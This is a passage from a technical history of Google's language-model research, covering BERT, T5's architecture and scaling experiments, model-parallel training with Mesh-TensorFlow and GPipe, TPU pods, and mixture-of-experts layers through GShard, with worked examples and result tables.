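Pandu Nayak, the vice president in charge of search, called BERT the biggest positive change in five years, according to *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* (Abril, 2019). Google extended BERT to more than 70 languages in December 2019, and by October 2020 was using it on almost every English query, according to Search Engine Land's *Google: BERT now used on almost every English query* (2020). Google's *How AI powers great search results* explains that BERT helps to retrieve and rank documents, alongside older systems. Google's current guide to its ranking systems still lists BERT, and Search Engine Roundtable, reporting on a 2025 court document, describes a model called RankEmbed BERT that is trained on 70 days of search logs and the scores of human raters. MUM, a later Google model that can generate text as well as read it, has only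 specialised uses in Search, such as queries about COVID-19 vaccines.

Google therefore had a use for a reading model in its main product within a year, which gave it a practical reason to keep improving BERT-like models, whatever its researchers thought about models that write.

### T5 turns every task into text

Roberts and Raffel (2020) pointed out in *Exploring Transfer Learning with T5* that BERT can output only a label or a stretch of its input. Their team at Google wanted a single model for both reading and writing tasks. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues introduced that model, T5 (short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer), in October 2019 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. T5 keeps both halves of the original Transformer, and for every task it takes text as input and writes text as output.

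A few words at the start of the input name the task. Given "translate English to German: That is good.", T5 should write "Das ist gut." Given "I hate pigeons" and "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity", it should write "entailment", because the second sentence follows from the first. T5 also writes numbers as text. For a task that rates the similarity of two sentences from 1 to 5, the team rounded the correct ratings to the nearest 0.2 and trained T5 to write strings such as "2.6". When the only valid answers were labels, T5 could still have written something else, such as "hamburger". The team would have marked this wrong, but it never happened.

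The pretraining task, span corruption, is a variation on BERT's. A program removes 15% of the tokens and puts a single marker in place of each run of missing ones. With letters for the markers, "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week" becomes:

Input: Thank you (A) me to your party (B) week.

Output: (A) for inviting (B) last (C)

The last marker ends the output. Unlike BERT, T5 has a decoder that writes the missing words from left to right, so its prediction of "inviting" can depend on "for".

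This also saves computation. In the final version, missing runs average three tokens. From a text of 500 tokens, the program removes 75 in 25 runs, so the encoder reads 500 − 75 + 25 = 450 tokens and the decoder writes 75 + 25 + 1 = 101. The decoder would write 500 if it had to reproduce the whole text.

Raffel and colleagues took their training data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Most of its text is menus, error messages, duplicates and other material that isn't natural language, so they filtered the April 2019 crawl with simple rules. They kept only lines ending in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, any word from a list of obscenities, or a curly bracket, which is a sign of computer code. They kept one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once. They thereby cut 6.1 terabytes of English text to about 750 gigabytes,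 which they named the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. English Wikipedia, by comparison, came to 16 gigabytes.

Models pretrained on the unfiltered text did worse on every task. Small, well-chosen collections sometimes did better than C4. Pretraining on books and Wikipedia gave a score of 73.2 on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, compared with 71.4 for C4. But long training runs would have to repeat a small collection many times. The team tested the effect of repetition by training on smaller portions of C4. Repeating the data 64 times did little harm, but repeating it 4,096 times lowered the SuperGLUE score to 59.3. The team recommended very large and varied datasets for training at large scale.

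### GPT's design comes last

Most of the T5 paper is a systematic comparison in which Raffel and colleagues started from one baseline model and changed one thing at a time. Their comparison of architectures is the most relevant to GPT because it included a decoder-only model like OpenAI's. Two of Raffel's co-authors, Shazeer and Peter Liu, had removed the encoder from their Wikipedia-writing model the year before.

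An encoder-decoder is hard to compare fairly with a decoder alone. With 12 layers in each half, it has about twice as many parameters as a 12-layer decoder but needs about the same computation, since each token passes through only one half. The team therefore also tested an encoder-decoder whose halves share parameters. Another candidate, the prefix language model, was a compromise. It has no separate encoder, but its tokens can draw on the whole input, and only the output is processed strictly from left to right.

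The table gives scores after pretraining and fine-tuning. P is the number of parameters in a 12-layer stack. All the models use about the same amount of computation. The SQuAD scores count only exact matches.

| Design | Pretraining task | Parameters | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | Filling gaps | 2P | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Encoder-decoder, shared parameters | Filling gaps | P | 82.8 | 80.6 | 70.7 |
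| Prefix language model | Filling gaps | P | 81.8 | 78.9 | 68.1 |
| Decoder only | Filling gaps | P | 74.7 | 61.1 | 55.0 |
| Encoder-decoder | Continuing text | 2P | 79.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 |
| Prefix language model | Continuing text | P | 79.7 | 76.9 | 64.9 |
| Decoder only (as in GPT) | Continuing text | P | 73.8 | 53.8 | 56.5 |

Among the pretrained designs, the GPT design came last on GLUE and SQuAD and next to last on SuperGLUE. On SQuAD it barely beat an encoder-decoder with no pretraining, which scored 50.3. The differences are far too large to be chance, since ten repeats of the baseline varied by only about 0.4 points on SuperGLUE.

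Most of the GPT design's deficit came from reading the input strictly left to right. When both were pretrained to continue text, the prefix language model beat the GPT design by 23 points on SQuAD and did as well as the encoder-decoder. The pretraining task made a smaller difference, and hardly any when the model had to generate text. In a separate test with encoder-decoders, BERT-style gap-filling beat text continuation by 69.9 to 65.3 on SuperGLUE, but the two scored about the same on English–German translation, at 26.8 and 26.9. The many ways of making gaps gave similar results, and Raffel and colleagues recommended choosing between them by how much computation they needed.

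### Four times the computation

Raffel and colleagues then tested different ways to use four times as much computation as their baseline. The baseline had 220 million parameters, and they had trained it on about 34 billion tokens. The translation column gives BLEU scores for English to German.

| Use of the computation | GLUE | SuperGLUE | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 83.28 | 71.36 | 26.98 |
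| Same model, four times the training steps | 85.33 | 74.72 | 27.08 |
| Same model, four times the text per step | 84.60 | 74.64 | 27.07 |
| Twice the size, twice the steps | 86.18 | 77.18 | 27.52 |
| Four times the size | 85.91 | 78.04 | 27.47 |
| Four separate models, averaged | 84.77 | 71.74 | 28.05 |

Every approach the T5 team tried helped to some extent, but making the model larger generally helped more than training the same model for longer. Averaging several models worked best for translation but barely helped on SuperGLUE. The team tested only a single fourfold increase in compute. Three months later, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI came to a similar preference for size, and they also had a formula for scaling further.

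The team did go well beyond it in practice. It trained five sizes of T5 on about a trillion tokens each, more than three times as many as GPT-3 would see. In the largest, it widened the small networks that follow each attention step to 65,536 units, because TPUs are most efficient at large matrix multiplications. SuperGLUE scores rose with every increase in size:

| Parameters | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|
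| 60 million | 63.3 |
| 220 million | 76.2 |
| 770 million | 82.3 |
| 3 billion | 86.4 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 |
| Best earlier system | 84.6 |
| Human baseline | 89.8 |

SuperGLUE consists of tasks that were beyond the systems of the time but that most college-educated English speakers could do. T5 came within a point of the human average. It scored well above people on the reading-comprehension tasks, which made Raffel and colleagues suspect that the scoring favoured machines. But it got only about 94% and 95% on two tests of common sense on which people score 100%.

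T5 set records on 18 of 24 tasks but on none of the translation tasks, which the team took as a sign that size and English-only pretraining might not be enough for translation. Its gains on SuperGLUE came mostly from size. Training the baseline on a trillion tokens raised the score by 2.5 points, and the team's other improvements added 1.7, while going from 220 million to 11 billion parameters added 12.7.

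### Did BERT and T5 lead away from GPT?

Google scaled up BERT's way of training in T5, though *What happened to BERT & T5?*, a later blog post on the decline of encoder models, opens by asking why nobody scaled BERT up if it worked so well. T5's largest version learned by filling gaps in text, as BERT did, and has over 30 times as many parameters as the larger BERT. Google did not scale up left-to-right prediction in a dense decoder in 2019, and the T5 comparison gave it good reasons not to.

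Those reasons depended on fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues also judged BERT after training it further on labelled examples. Raffel and colleagues described how GPT-2, without such training, summarised a document when prompted with "TL;DR:", but they wrote that their focus was "transfer learning rather than zero-shot learning". They didn't test what a model could do from its input alone. *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022) describes the same split across the field, with different designs used for different applications.

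The ranking of designs depends on how the models are trained and tested. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (2022) compared designs on tasks the models had seen no examples of. A left-to-right decoder trained to continue text did best straight after pretraining, but an encoder-decoder trained with masking did best after fine-tuning on a mixture of other tasks. So the T5 team drew a reasonable conclusion from its experiments, but someone in 2019 who used its tables to choose a model for prompting would have rejected the design that worked best for that purpose.

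On size and data, however, the T5 paper gave some support to scaling up. Raffel and colleagues introduced their scaling experiments with the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. They concluded that scaling up might well remain a promising way to improve. But they also noted that large models are inconvenient, called for research into cheaper ones, and hoped for good results without training on a trillion tokens. Their case for scaling gave reasons to build a larger T5 at some point, but it fell well short of the scaling hypothesis.

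T5 could also write. In February 2020, three months before GPT-3, Roberts and Raffel noted that continuing a text is a special case of filling gaps, where the gap comes at the end. They fine-tuned T5 to fill a blank with roughly a given number of words. When the requested insertion in "I love peanut butter and ____ sandwiches" was long, T5 produced a rambling page of recipes and reminiscences. They also fine-tuned it to answer trivia questions from memory, and it beat its developers in a pub quiz.

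In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021), Google researchers adapted T5 to respond to prompts. They wanted to steer a model by training only a few vectors placed in front of its input, while keeping its own parameters fixed. A T5 model trained only on span corruption had never been given text without markers, and it had learned to begin every output with one. So the researchers trained it further to continue ordinary text. According to *Controlled Text Generation using T5 based Encoder-Decoder Soft Prompt Tuning* (2022), this took 100,000 extra steps, a tenth of the million in T5's original pretraining, and the adapted model responded better to these trained vectors. *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) describes a conversion in the other direction, which starts from the parameters of Gemma 2, a decoder-only model, and trains them further as an encoder-decoder.

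The choice between T5's design and GPT's was therefore fairly easy to reverse. But the prompt-tuning work appeared in April 2021, almost a year after GPT-3, and its stated aim was to make T5 more like GPT-3. It is good evidence that Google could have adapted its largest dense model for prompting in 2020, but it gives no reason to think Google would have wanted to without OpenAI's example.

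## How did Google learn to train models too large for one chip?

The largest T5 has 11 billion parameters, far too many to train on any single chip Google had in 2019. In November 2018, Google had published two systems for spreading a model over many chips, Mesh-TensorFlow and GPipe.

The main obstacle was memory. A slow chip can still finish a job eventually, but a chip that can't hold the model can't start. During training, every parameter needs a gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in that parameter. The optimizer, the procedure that uses the gradients to adjust the parameters, also keeps records of its own. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on saving memory, added up these needs for Adam, a popular optimizer, with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Their count gives the following totals for a model with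 five billion parameters:

| Contents of memory | Bytes per parameter | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (16-bit) | 2 | 10 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 10 GB |
| More precise copy of the parameters (32-bit) | 4 | 20 GB |
| Adam's running average of each gradient | 4 | 20 GB |
| Adam's record of how much each gradient varies | 4 | 20 GB |
| All of these | 16 | 80 GB |

Each chip of the TPUv2, Google's first TPU for training, had two cores with 8 GB of memory each, according to AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform*. The parameters alone would not have fit in one core's memory, and training would have needed the memory of ten cores. The next version, the TPUv3, had 16 GB per core. Some optimizers store fewer values for each parameter, but they didn't save enough memory to fit training on one core. *GPipe* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2018)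 reports 59.5 GB for a model with 5.3 billion parameters, using an optimizer that needs 12 bytes for each.

A network also has to store each layer's intermediate results, or activations, until it has computed the gradients. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate that these take about 60 GB for GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, when it trains on 32 texts of a thousand tokens at once. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them later reduces this to about 8 GB but increases computation by a third.

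### Splitting the data or splitting the model

Most engineers who trained on many chips in 2018 used data parallelism:

1. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model.
2. Each chip takes a different share of the batch, the group of examples for one training step, and computes gradients from it.
3. The chips add up their gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which leaves every chip with the total.
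4. Each chip makes the same change to its copy, so the copies stay identical.

This works well on large clusters because all-reduce adds little traffic per chip as the cluster grows. By the standard formula in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of N chips sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients. That equals the size of the gradients for two chips and just under twice their size for 512. But adding chips doesn't reduce the memory each one needs, since every chip must still hold the whole model.

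Model parallelism gives each chip only part of the model. Jeff Dean told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he tried both model and data parallelism on a 32-processor machine for his undergraduate thesis in 1990, when neural networks still needed about a million times more computing power to be useful. Google later used model parallelism in its translation system, where engineers assigned eight LSTM layers to eight graphics processors by hand. At Google's TensorFlow Dev Summit in 2019, Shazeer said that this worked but took a lot of effort, and that giving thousands of cores their own operations would make the program enormous.

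### Mesh-TensorFlow

*Mesh-TensorFlow* (Shazeer, Cheng and colleagues, 2018) generalizes data parallelism, which is simple because every chip runs the same program and one rule determines where the numbers go. The chips divide up any table of numbers that has a batch dimension, meaning one row per training example, and each chip gets a full copy of any table that doesn't, such as the parameters. Mesh-TensorFlow lets the engineer apply the same rule to any other dimension.

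The engineer first names the dimensions of every table, for example "batch" and "hidden", and arranges the processors in a grid, or mesh, such as 16 rows by 32 columns. A short list called the layout then matches names to directions in the mesh. "Batch to rows, hidden to columns" means that each row of processors handles a sixteenth of the examples and each column handles a thirty-second of the hidden units. The software works out the rest, including where the processors have to add up their results. It rejects layouts that split two dimensions of one table along the same direction of the mesh, because parts of the table would be missing. One processor would hold the first hidden units for the first examples and another the last hidden units for the last examples, but no processor would hold the last hidden units for the first examples.

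Shazeer's slides explain this with two matrices:

Y = ReLU(XW)V

X is the input, and multiplying it by W gives the hidden layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and V turns the result into the output, Y. The small two-layer network inside each Transformer layer has this form. Suppose the input is (1, 2), the rows of W are (3, 0) and (−1, 2), and the rows of V are (2, 5) and (1, −1). The hidden layer is then 1 × (3, 0) + 2 × (−1, 2) = (1, 4), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is 1 × (2, 5) + 4 × (1, −1) = (6, 1).

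Two chips can share this work in several ways:

- **Split the batch.** Each chip takes half the examples and keeps all of W and V. The chips exchange nothing while computing the output, but afterwards they must add up their gradients for W and V.
- **Split the hidden layer.** Each chip keeps one column of W and the matching row of V. One chip computes a hidden value of 1 and then 1 × (2, 5) = (2, 5). The other computes 4 and then 4 × (1, −1) = (4, −4). Neither result is the output, so the chips add them to get (6, 1). On the way back, they add up their gradients for X in the same way.
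- **Split the input and output.** Each chip takes one input number and one row of W, which gives (3, 0) on one chip and (−2, 4) on the other. They must add these before applying ReLU. If they applied it first, they would get (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4) instead of (1, 4). Each chip then computes one of the two output numbers by itself.

The best choice depends on the layer and batch sizes. In the largest language model that Shazeer and colleagues trained, this network's inputs and outputs each have 1,024 numbers, its hidden layer has 262,144, and each batch contains 65,536 tokens. The table applies their formulas to one pair of matrices of this size on 512 cores.

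| Layout | Parameters on each core | Values each core must add to others' |
|---|---|---|
| Batch split 512 ways | 537 million | 537 million |
| Hidden layer split 512 ways | 1 million | 134 million |
| Batch split 16 ways, hidden layer 32 ways | 17 million | 25 million |

Combining the two kinds of parallelism thus cuts communication to less than a twentieth of what data parallelism would need. The model still fits because splitting it 32 ways leaves each core with about 150 million parameters, or roughly 2.5 GB at 16 bytes each.

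Shazeer and colleagues split a Transformer's hidden layers, attention heads and vocabulary across cores. Every expensive operation involves exactly one of these, so all the cores have work to do. Choosing such a layout still required what Shazeer in 2019 called "a well-trained human". Google's GShard made this easier the next year by automating much of the splitting.

### A five-billion-parameter language model in 2018

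Shazeer and colleagues used the system to train Transformer decoders of increasing size on two collections of text, the billion-word benchmark and Wikipedia. The table gives perplexities for five of the seven sizes. The two columns aren't comparable, because one gives perplexity per word and the other per smaller piece of text.

| Parameters | Billion-word benchmark | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 billion | 35.0 | 8.74 |
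| 0.37 billion | 28.9 | 7.44 |
| 1.28 billion | 25.1 | 6.55 |
| 2.48 billion | 24.1 | 6.24 |
| 4.90 billion | 24.0 | 6.01 |

The largest model's perplexity fell from 24.0 to 23.5 when the team made its predictions slightly less confident. That beat the 23.7 Jozefowicz and colleagues had reached with a collection of models. But the last doubling in size barely helped on the benchmark. The model had gone through the same 800 million or so words ten times, and the team suspected it was overfitting, or learning peculiarities of its training text. On Wikipedia, with over 5 billion tokens, perplexity was still improving with size.

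Translation results depended on data in a similar way. The largest translation model had 2.9 billion parameters and scored 43.9 BLEU from English to French, a record and 2.1 points above the original Transformer. For German, which had an eighth as many training sentences, a mid-sized model scored highest, at 27.5, and the largest model scored 26.7.

The 4.9-billion-parameter language model is a dense, autoregressive decoder, like the GPT models, and more than three times the size of GPT-2, which came out three months later. So Google didn't need OpenAI to show it how to build a large model of this kind. But training the model took little computation. It ran for thirteen hours, which at the 6 × 10^15 operations per second the team reports for its largest models comes to about 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, three times as much as GPT-1 and about a thousandth of GPT-3. Shazeer and colleagues also judged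 the model by perplexity alone, without fine-tuning it as OpenAI did with GPT-1 or prompting it as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), a leading machine learning conference, one reviewer described the main result as "a better BLEU score from the ability to run a bigger model" and doubted that this was significant enough. The reviewer became more favourable after learning that Google would release the code.

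### GPipe

GPipe divides a network between layers instead of within them. With 24 layers and four chips, the first chip gets layers 1 to 6, the second 7 to 12, and so on. Each chip needs the output of the one before it, so if a batch goes through in one piece, only one chip works at a time.

Huang and colleagues reduced the waiting by cutting each batch into micro-batches. Here three chips process micro-batches A, B and C:

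| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip 1 | A | B | C | idle | idle |
| Chip 2 | idle | A | B | C | idle |
| Chip 3 | idle | idle | A | B | C |

The gradients then flow back through the chips in the opposite direction. With K chips and M micro-batches, the idle share of the time is

(K − 1) / (M + K − 1)

which is 2/5 in the table. Four chips are idle 75% of the time with an undivided batch and 16% of the time with 16 micro-batches. Huang and colleagues found the loss negligible once there were at least four times as many micro-batches as chips, partly because chips can use some of the waiting time to recompute activations. With 32 micro-batches, going from two chips to eight made a Transformer train 3.5 times as fast. The parameters change only after the whole batch has gone through, so the method gives the same updates however many chips share the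 work.

With GPipe, chips exchange only the activations at the boundaries between groups of layers, and the corresponding gradients on the way back. GPipe therefore also ran well on graphics processors without fast links, where Mesh-TensorFlow's constant all-reduce operations would have been slow. But each layer has to fit on one chip. A layer of the 4.9-billion-parameter model has about 800 million parameters, which at 12 bytes each would not have fit in a TPUv2 core's memory.

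In a July 2019 revision of their paper, Huang and colleagues described a Transformer with 128 layers and 6 billion parameters, spread over 16 accelerators. They trained it on 25 billion examples to translate 102 languages into English. On 100 language pairs, it beat separate 350-million-parameter models that were each trained on a single pair. Increasing the model's size from 400 million to 1.3 billion parameters improved translation for all the languages, but the gains diminished after that. Very deep networks were also hard to train, because after a few thousand steps their predictions could become so extreme that the gradients exploded. To prevent this, the team had to shrink the initial weights and cap the scores entering the final softmax.

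They also measured how large a Transformer could fit in memory. On 128 TPUv3 cores, the limit was 83.9 billion parameters, almost half the size of GPT-3. They didn't report training a model of that size, but ten months before GPT-3, memory no longer limited Google's dense models to about 10 billion parameters.

### TPU pods

Mesh-TensorFlow depended on fast connections between chips, which Google had built into its TPU pods. A pod is a cluster whose chips link directly to their neighbours in a grid that wraps around at the edges. A TPUv2 pod combined 64 units of four chips each, with 512 cores in total. Its peak speed was 11.5 × 10^15 operations per second and it had 4 TB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2017* (2017). At 16 bytes per parameter, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 2.8 TB.

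Shazeer and colleagues kept such a pod running at over half its peak speed on their largest models. On other hardware, splitting layers across machines could be very inefficient. Rajbhandari and colleagues tested a 40-billion-parameter model on two linked Nvidia machines, using Nvidia's own software for splitting layers, and got less than 5% of the hardware's peak speed. They were promoting an alternative, but they attributed the result to communication being much slower between machines than within one, a weakness that pods address.

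Pods also ran nothing besides training. According to ServeTheHome's *Thank You For the Supercomputers* (2025), Shazeer recalled that Google engineers had often trained on a thousand ordinary processors, which slowed down whenever they had to do other work, such as crawling the web. These slowdowns are especially harmful when every processor has to finish before the next training step can begin.

### "So build a supercomputer"

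In his August 2025 keynote at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design, Shazeer showed a set of slides headed "Flashback to 2018". They begin with sample articles on Abraham Lincoln generated by two language models trained on Wikipedia without its real Lincoln article. The model with 33 million parameters described Lincoln as "an American voodoo activist and former alcoholic". The one with 5 billion described him as a lawyer and politician who was president from March 1861 until his assassination in April 1865, but wrongly labelled him the 19th president and gave his birthplace as Newark, New Jersey. Shazeer noted that the samples were "mildly cherry-picked".

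The slides then list generalization, speed and memory as reasons for keeping language models small, and Shazeer rejects all three. If a large model generalizes poorly, Shazeer's answer is that "your training set is too small", and the web has trillions of words. If memory is the problem, it is because "you don't have Mesh-TensorFlow". Shazeer also credits OpenAI for pretraining and fine-tuning on the generalization slide.

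The reply on speed is "your computer is too slow", and it comes with a calculation. Training cost grows with the square of the number of parameters, because a larger model needs more operations per token and also more tokens. Shazeer uses the same six operations per parameter and token that Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI would publish in 2020, and gives two cases:

| Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP | Time | Operations per second |
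|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^9 | 10^9 | 6 × 10^18 | 1 day | 10^14 |
| 10^11 | 10^11 | 6 × 10^22 | 1 week | 10^17 |

The arithmetic is right. A week has 604,800 seconds, so the larger model needs 9.9 × 10^16 operations per second. The smaller one needs 0.7 × 10^14, which Shazeer rounded up to the speed of a single four-chip TPU unit renting for $1.35 an hour. A thousand units for a week would have cost about $227,000 at that price, although Shazeer didn't claim on the slide that a linked supercomputer could be rented at that rate. On the next slide, he proposed building one.

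The larger model would have had more than half as many parameters as GPT-3 and trained on a third as many tokens, so it would have taken only about a fifth of the computation. That is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 that defines a GPT-scale model. At the speed Shazeer and colleagues achieved, a TPUv2 pod would have needed almost four months to train it. But a TPUv3 pod had a peak of over 10^17 operations per second and 32 TB of memory, according to a 2021 tutorial by Google. At half that peak, it could have trained the model in two weeks.

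These slides are the clearest evidence that someone at Google saw a dense model of nearly GPT-3's size as a practical goal before GPT-2 existed. Shazeer chose them seven years later and followed them with a slide reading "I Told You So", so hindsight may have influenced his choice. But most of their content has independent support. The Mesh-TensorFlow paper describes the same system and a model of the same size, and the 2019 talk includes the same two-matrix example and the same case for giant models. The cost calculation is in neither, so we have only Shazeer's word for its date.

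If the date is right, the target of 10^11 parameters didn't come from OpenAI, whose largest published language model then had 117 million. Shazeer did credit OpenAI with the training method. He proposed to fine-tune the model, and the slides contain nothing like few-shot prompting.

One researcher's slides can't show what the company intended, or whether anyone who controlled its computers backed the idea. Even Shazeer's own next step differed from the slides, since the goal in the 2019 talk was a trillion parameters with "some well-placed sparsity". Shazeer also mentioned having already run models with up to a couple of hundred billion parameters. Google's next large dense model was T5, which the team trained with Mesh-TensorFlow and whose paper Shazeer co-wrote. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, more than half the computation on the 2018 slide, but T5 had only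 a ninth as many parameters as the model on that slide.

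## Why did Google's largest models use only some of their parameters for each token?

The computation needed to train a dense model rises roughly with the square of its size. The number of parameters limits how much a network can absorb, so Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted a model with far more parameters than anyone could practically run at once. In January 2017, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, they proposed a mixture-of-experts layer, which contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Adding experts makes the model larger but hardly changes the computation per token.

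Mixtures of experts go back to 1991. The Google Brain team, which included Jeff Dean and Geoffrey Hinton, found a practical way to have thousands of experts and run only a handful.

### The layer of 2017

The Transformer was still five months away, so the team placed the new layer between two LSTM layers. It handles each word as follows:

1. A gating network multiplies the word's vector by a matrix of learned parameters, which gives a score for every expert.
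2. It adds some random noise to the scores and keeps only the highest few, usually four.
3. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. Every other expert gets a weight of zero.
4. The chosen experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights.

If x is the word's vector, E_i(x) the output of expert i and G_i(x) its weight, the layer computes

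y = G_1(x) E_1(x) + G_2(x) E_2(x) + … + G_n(x) E_n(x)

and the computer can skip every term whose weight is zero.

Splitting the words among thousands of experts leaves each expert with little work, and graphics processors are inefficient on small jobs. In one setup, 16 processors shared a batch of about 300,000 words, and each word went to 4 of 4,096 experts. If every processor had kept its own copy of every expert, each copy would have received about 18 words. The team instead kept a single copy of each expert and sent it the words assigned to it from all 16 processors, about 290 in total.

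The gating network also tended to choose the same few experts. An expert that receives more words improves faster, so the network chooses it even more often. To prevent this, the team added terms to the training loss that penalised uneven use. In a model with 256 experts, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load without the penalties and 1.14 times with them. With the penalties, perplexity on the billion-word benchmark fell from 39.8 to 35.6.

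In a translation model with the same kind of layer, the experts came to specialise. One mostly received words about speed, such as "rapidly" and "swiftly". Another received the word "a" in phrases about importance or leadership, such as "plays a central".

The largest experiment used 100 billion words of shuffled sentences from Google's internal news collection. The table treats one multiplication plus one addition as a single operation, and its counts exclude the output layer.

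| Model | Parameters | Operations per word | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-word n-gram model | 76 billion | about 10 | 45.3 |
| LSTM without experts | 0.1 billion | 8.4 million | 47.0 |
| 1,024 experts | 1.2 billion | 8.5 million | 32.7 |
| 16,384 experts | 17.3 billion | 8.8 million | 29.7 |
| 65,536 experts | 68.9 billion | 9.2 million | 28.9 |
| 131,072 experts | 137.7 billion | 9.7 million | 29.2 |

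The model with 65,536 experts had 39% lower perplexity than the plain LSTM and used about 10% more computation. Perplexity rose slightly in the largest model, possibly because that model was too sparse. The n-gram model is an even more extreme case of many parameters and little computation.

In January 2017, Google already had a language model with more than three quarters as many parameters as GPT-3, but it did less than a ten-thousandth as much computation per token. Shazeer and colleagues wrote that their goal was to train a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words. GPT-1 came out 17 months later, so Google's interest in very large language models did not come from OpenAI.

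### How GShard routes tokens

In June 2020, a month after GPT-3 came out, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues published *GShard*, which put mixture-of-experts layers into a Transformer that translates 100 languages into English. In every second layer, they replaced the small two-layer network that follows attention with a set of experts and sent each token to at most two of them.

Each expert has a capacity, the most tokens it can accept from a batch. Experts need this limit because TPU programs must fix the size of every table of numbers in advance. GShard sets the limit at twice the number of tokens divided by the number of experts, which is just enough if the tokens spread out evenly.

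Suppose the batch is "the dog barked loudly" and the layer has four experts, A to D, so each can accept 2 × 4 / 4 = 2 tokens. The gating network uses softmax to give every token a probability for every expert. These probabilities are made up:

| Token | A | B | C | D | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A (0.625) | B (0.375) |
| dog | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | A (0.75) | C (0.25) |
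| barked | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | A (0.6) | B (0.4) |
| loudly | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.18 | B (0.8) | D (0.2) |

The weights in brackets are the two highest probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. For "the", they are 0.50 / 0.80 and 0.30 / 0.80. The program then assigns the tokens:

1. It goes through the first choices in order. "The" and "dog" go to A, which then has no room for "barked". "Loudly" goes to B.
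2. It goes through the second choices. An expert with a small weight contributes little, so the program uses it only some of the time, with a probability of twice its weight. "The" has a 75% chance of also going to B. Suppose it does, which fills B.
3. "Dog" has a 50% chance of also going to C. Suppose it doesn't. The second choice for "barked" is B, which is full. "Loudly" has a 40% chance of also going to D, and suppose it does.
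4. The experts run. The output for "the" is 0.625 times A's output plus 0.375 times B's. If A produces (8, 0) and B produces (0, 8), this comes to (5, 3).

Both experts for "barked" were full, so the token has overflowed. It skips them and goes on to the next layer with its vector unchanged.

C, meanwhile, has done nothing. To spread the work, training also tries to reduce an auxiliary loss:

auxiliary loss = (1/E) × the sum over all experts of (c/S) × m

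Here E is the number of experts and S the number of tokens. For each expert, c is the number of tokens that have it as their first choice, and m is its average probability across all the tokens. For A, c/S is 3/4 and m is 0.4075. For B, they are 1/4 and 0.36. C and D are no token's first choice, so they add nothing to the loss. The loss is (0.75 × 0.4075 + 0.25 × 0.36) / 4, or about 0.099. If the four experts were used equally, it would be 0.0625.

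The count c changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The formula therefore multiplies it by the average probability m, which changes smoothly. The penalty on m is largest for the most popular expert, so in the example, training would lower the probabilities for A.

In training, a batch had about 4 million tokens and a layer had up to 2,048 experts. Assigning the tokens one at a time would have left most of the hardware idle, so the program divided them into groups and assigned all the groups in parallel, giving each group a share of every expert's capacity.

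### Splitting the model automatically

Each TPU core held one expert from every mixture-of-experts layer, plus a full copy of the rest of the model. The cores had to send tokens to one another for the experts to process, then send the results back. Programming such exchanges by hand took a lot of work, and any change to the model could mean redoing it.

With GShard, an engineer writes the model as if for one very large chip and then annotates a few tables of numbers. A "replicate" annotation copies the gating parameters to every core. A "split" annotation divides the tokens by group before the gating step, and another divides them by expert after it. Google's compiler, which translates the code into instructions for the chips, works out how to divide the other tables and adds the communication between cores. By contrast, Mesh-TensorFlow required engineers to rewrite the model using its own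 library.

The compiler produces a single program for all the cores, so compiling takes about as long for thousands of cores as for a few. Exchanging tokens takes longer as cores are added, because data has to travel further across the grid, but the time grows only with the square root of the number of cores. In Lepikhin and colleagues' measurements, the exchange took 9 times as long with 128 times as many cores.

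### Results of GShard

The team trained its sparse models on about 13 billion examples from the web until each had processed a trillion tokens. The table gives the average BLEU score over all the languages. A core-year is one TPUv3 core running for a year.

| Model | Parameters | Core-years | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models, one per language | 0.4 billion each | 29 | 30.8 |
| Dense, 96 layers | 2.3 billion | 235.5 | 36.9 |
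| 128 experts per layer, 12 layers | 12.5 billion | 1.9 | 36.7 |
| 128 experts per layer, 36 layers | 37 billion | 6.1 | 39.0 |
| 512 experts per layer, 36 layers | 150 billion | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| 2,048 experts per layer, 12 layers | 200 billion | 7.5 | 41.3 |
| 2,048 experts per layer, 36 layers | 600 billion | 22.4 | 44.3 |

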